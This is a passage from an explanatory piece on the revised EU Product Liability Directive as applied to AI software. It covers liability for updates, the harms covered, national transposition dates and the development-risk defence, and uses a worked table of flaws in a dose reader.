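A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use that defence if the cause is software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. So if changes in the world make a model unsafe and the company can still update it, the company cannot rely only on the model having been sound at release. Many people would call this a robustness failure, but classifying it that way would not give the company a defence.

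The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough. Someone the police wrongly arrested after a false face match might therefore have no claim under it, however badly the supplier had tested the model.

### National laws and the starting date

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and several law firms still give that date. Because the old directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, those released on that day would have fallen under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this. Older products stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules;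 Different Routes* (2026) notes.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Until a country passes its law, the directive generally does not bind private companies there.

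The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Flaws that nobody could have discovered

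A European manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That means the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whether or not the company had it. This is much harder to prove than that no reasonable test would have found the defect, because what counts as reasonable testing depends on cost and on what testers could be expected to think of.

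| Flaw in the dose reader | Would a reasonable test have found it? | Could anyone have discovered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creases, which Birch missed with 50 scans | Yes | Yes |
| Creases, which Ash missed with 1,500 scans | Very probably, but Ash was unlucky | Yes |
| A fault in one scan in a million | Probably not, because a test would need about 3 million scans | Yes, at great expense |
| A fault on paper that did not exist at release | No | Not at release, but perhaps later |

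Only the last flaw gives the company a real chance of using the defence. A field-intrinsic fault, which is inherently hard to find before release, may still be legally discoverable, because a known method would have revealed it if somebody had tried the right input. The Epic sepsis model's late alerts would not qualify for the defence, because the hospital records needed to find them already existed.

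The defence is even narrower for software. The directive itself and one passage of its preamble refer to knowledge at the time of release "or" while the product was within the manufacturer's control, but another passage refers only to the period of control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. If courts look only at that period, a company that could not have known about the new paper in January may lose the defence once hospitals start reporting errors in June.

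Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and can introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. Where an exclusion applies, a manufacturer could be liable even if it proved that nobody could have tested the product better.
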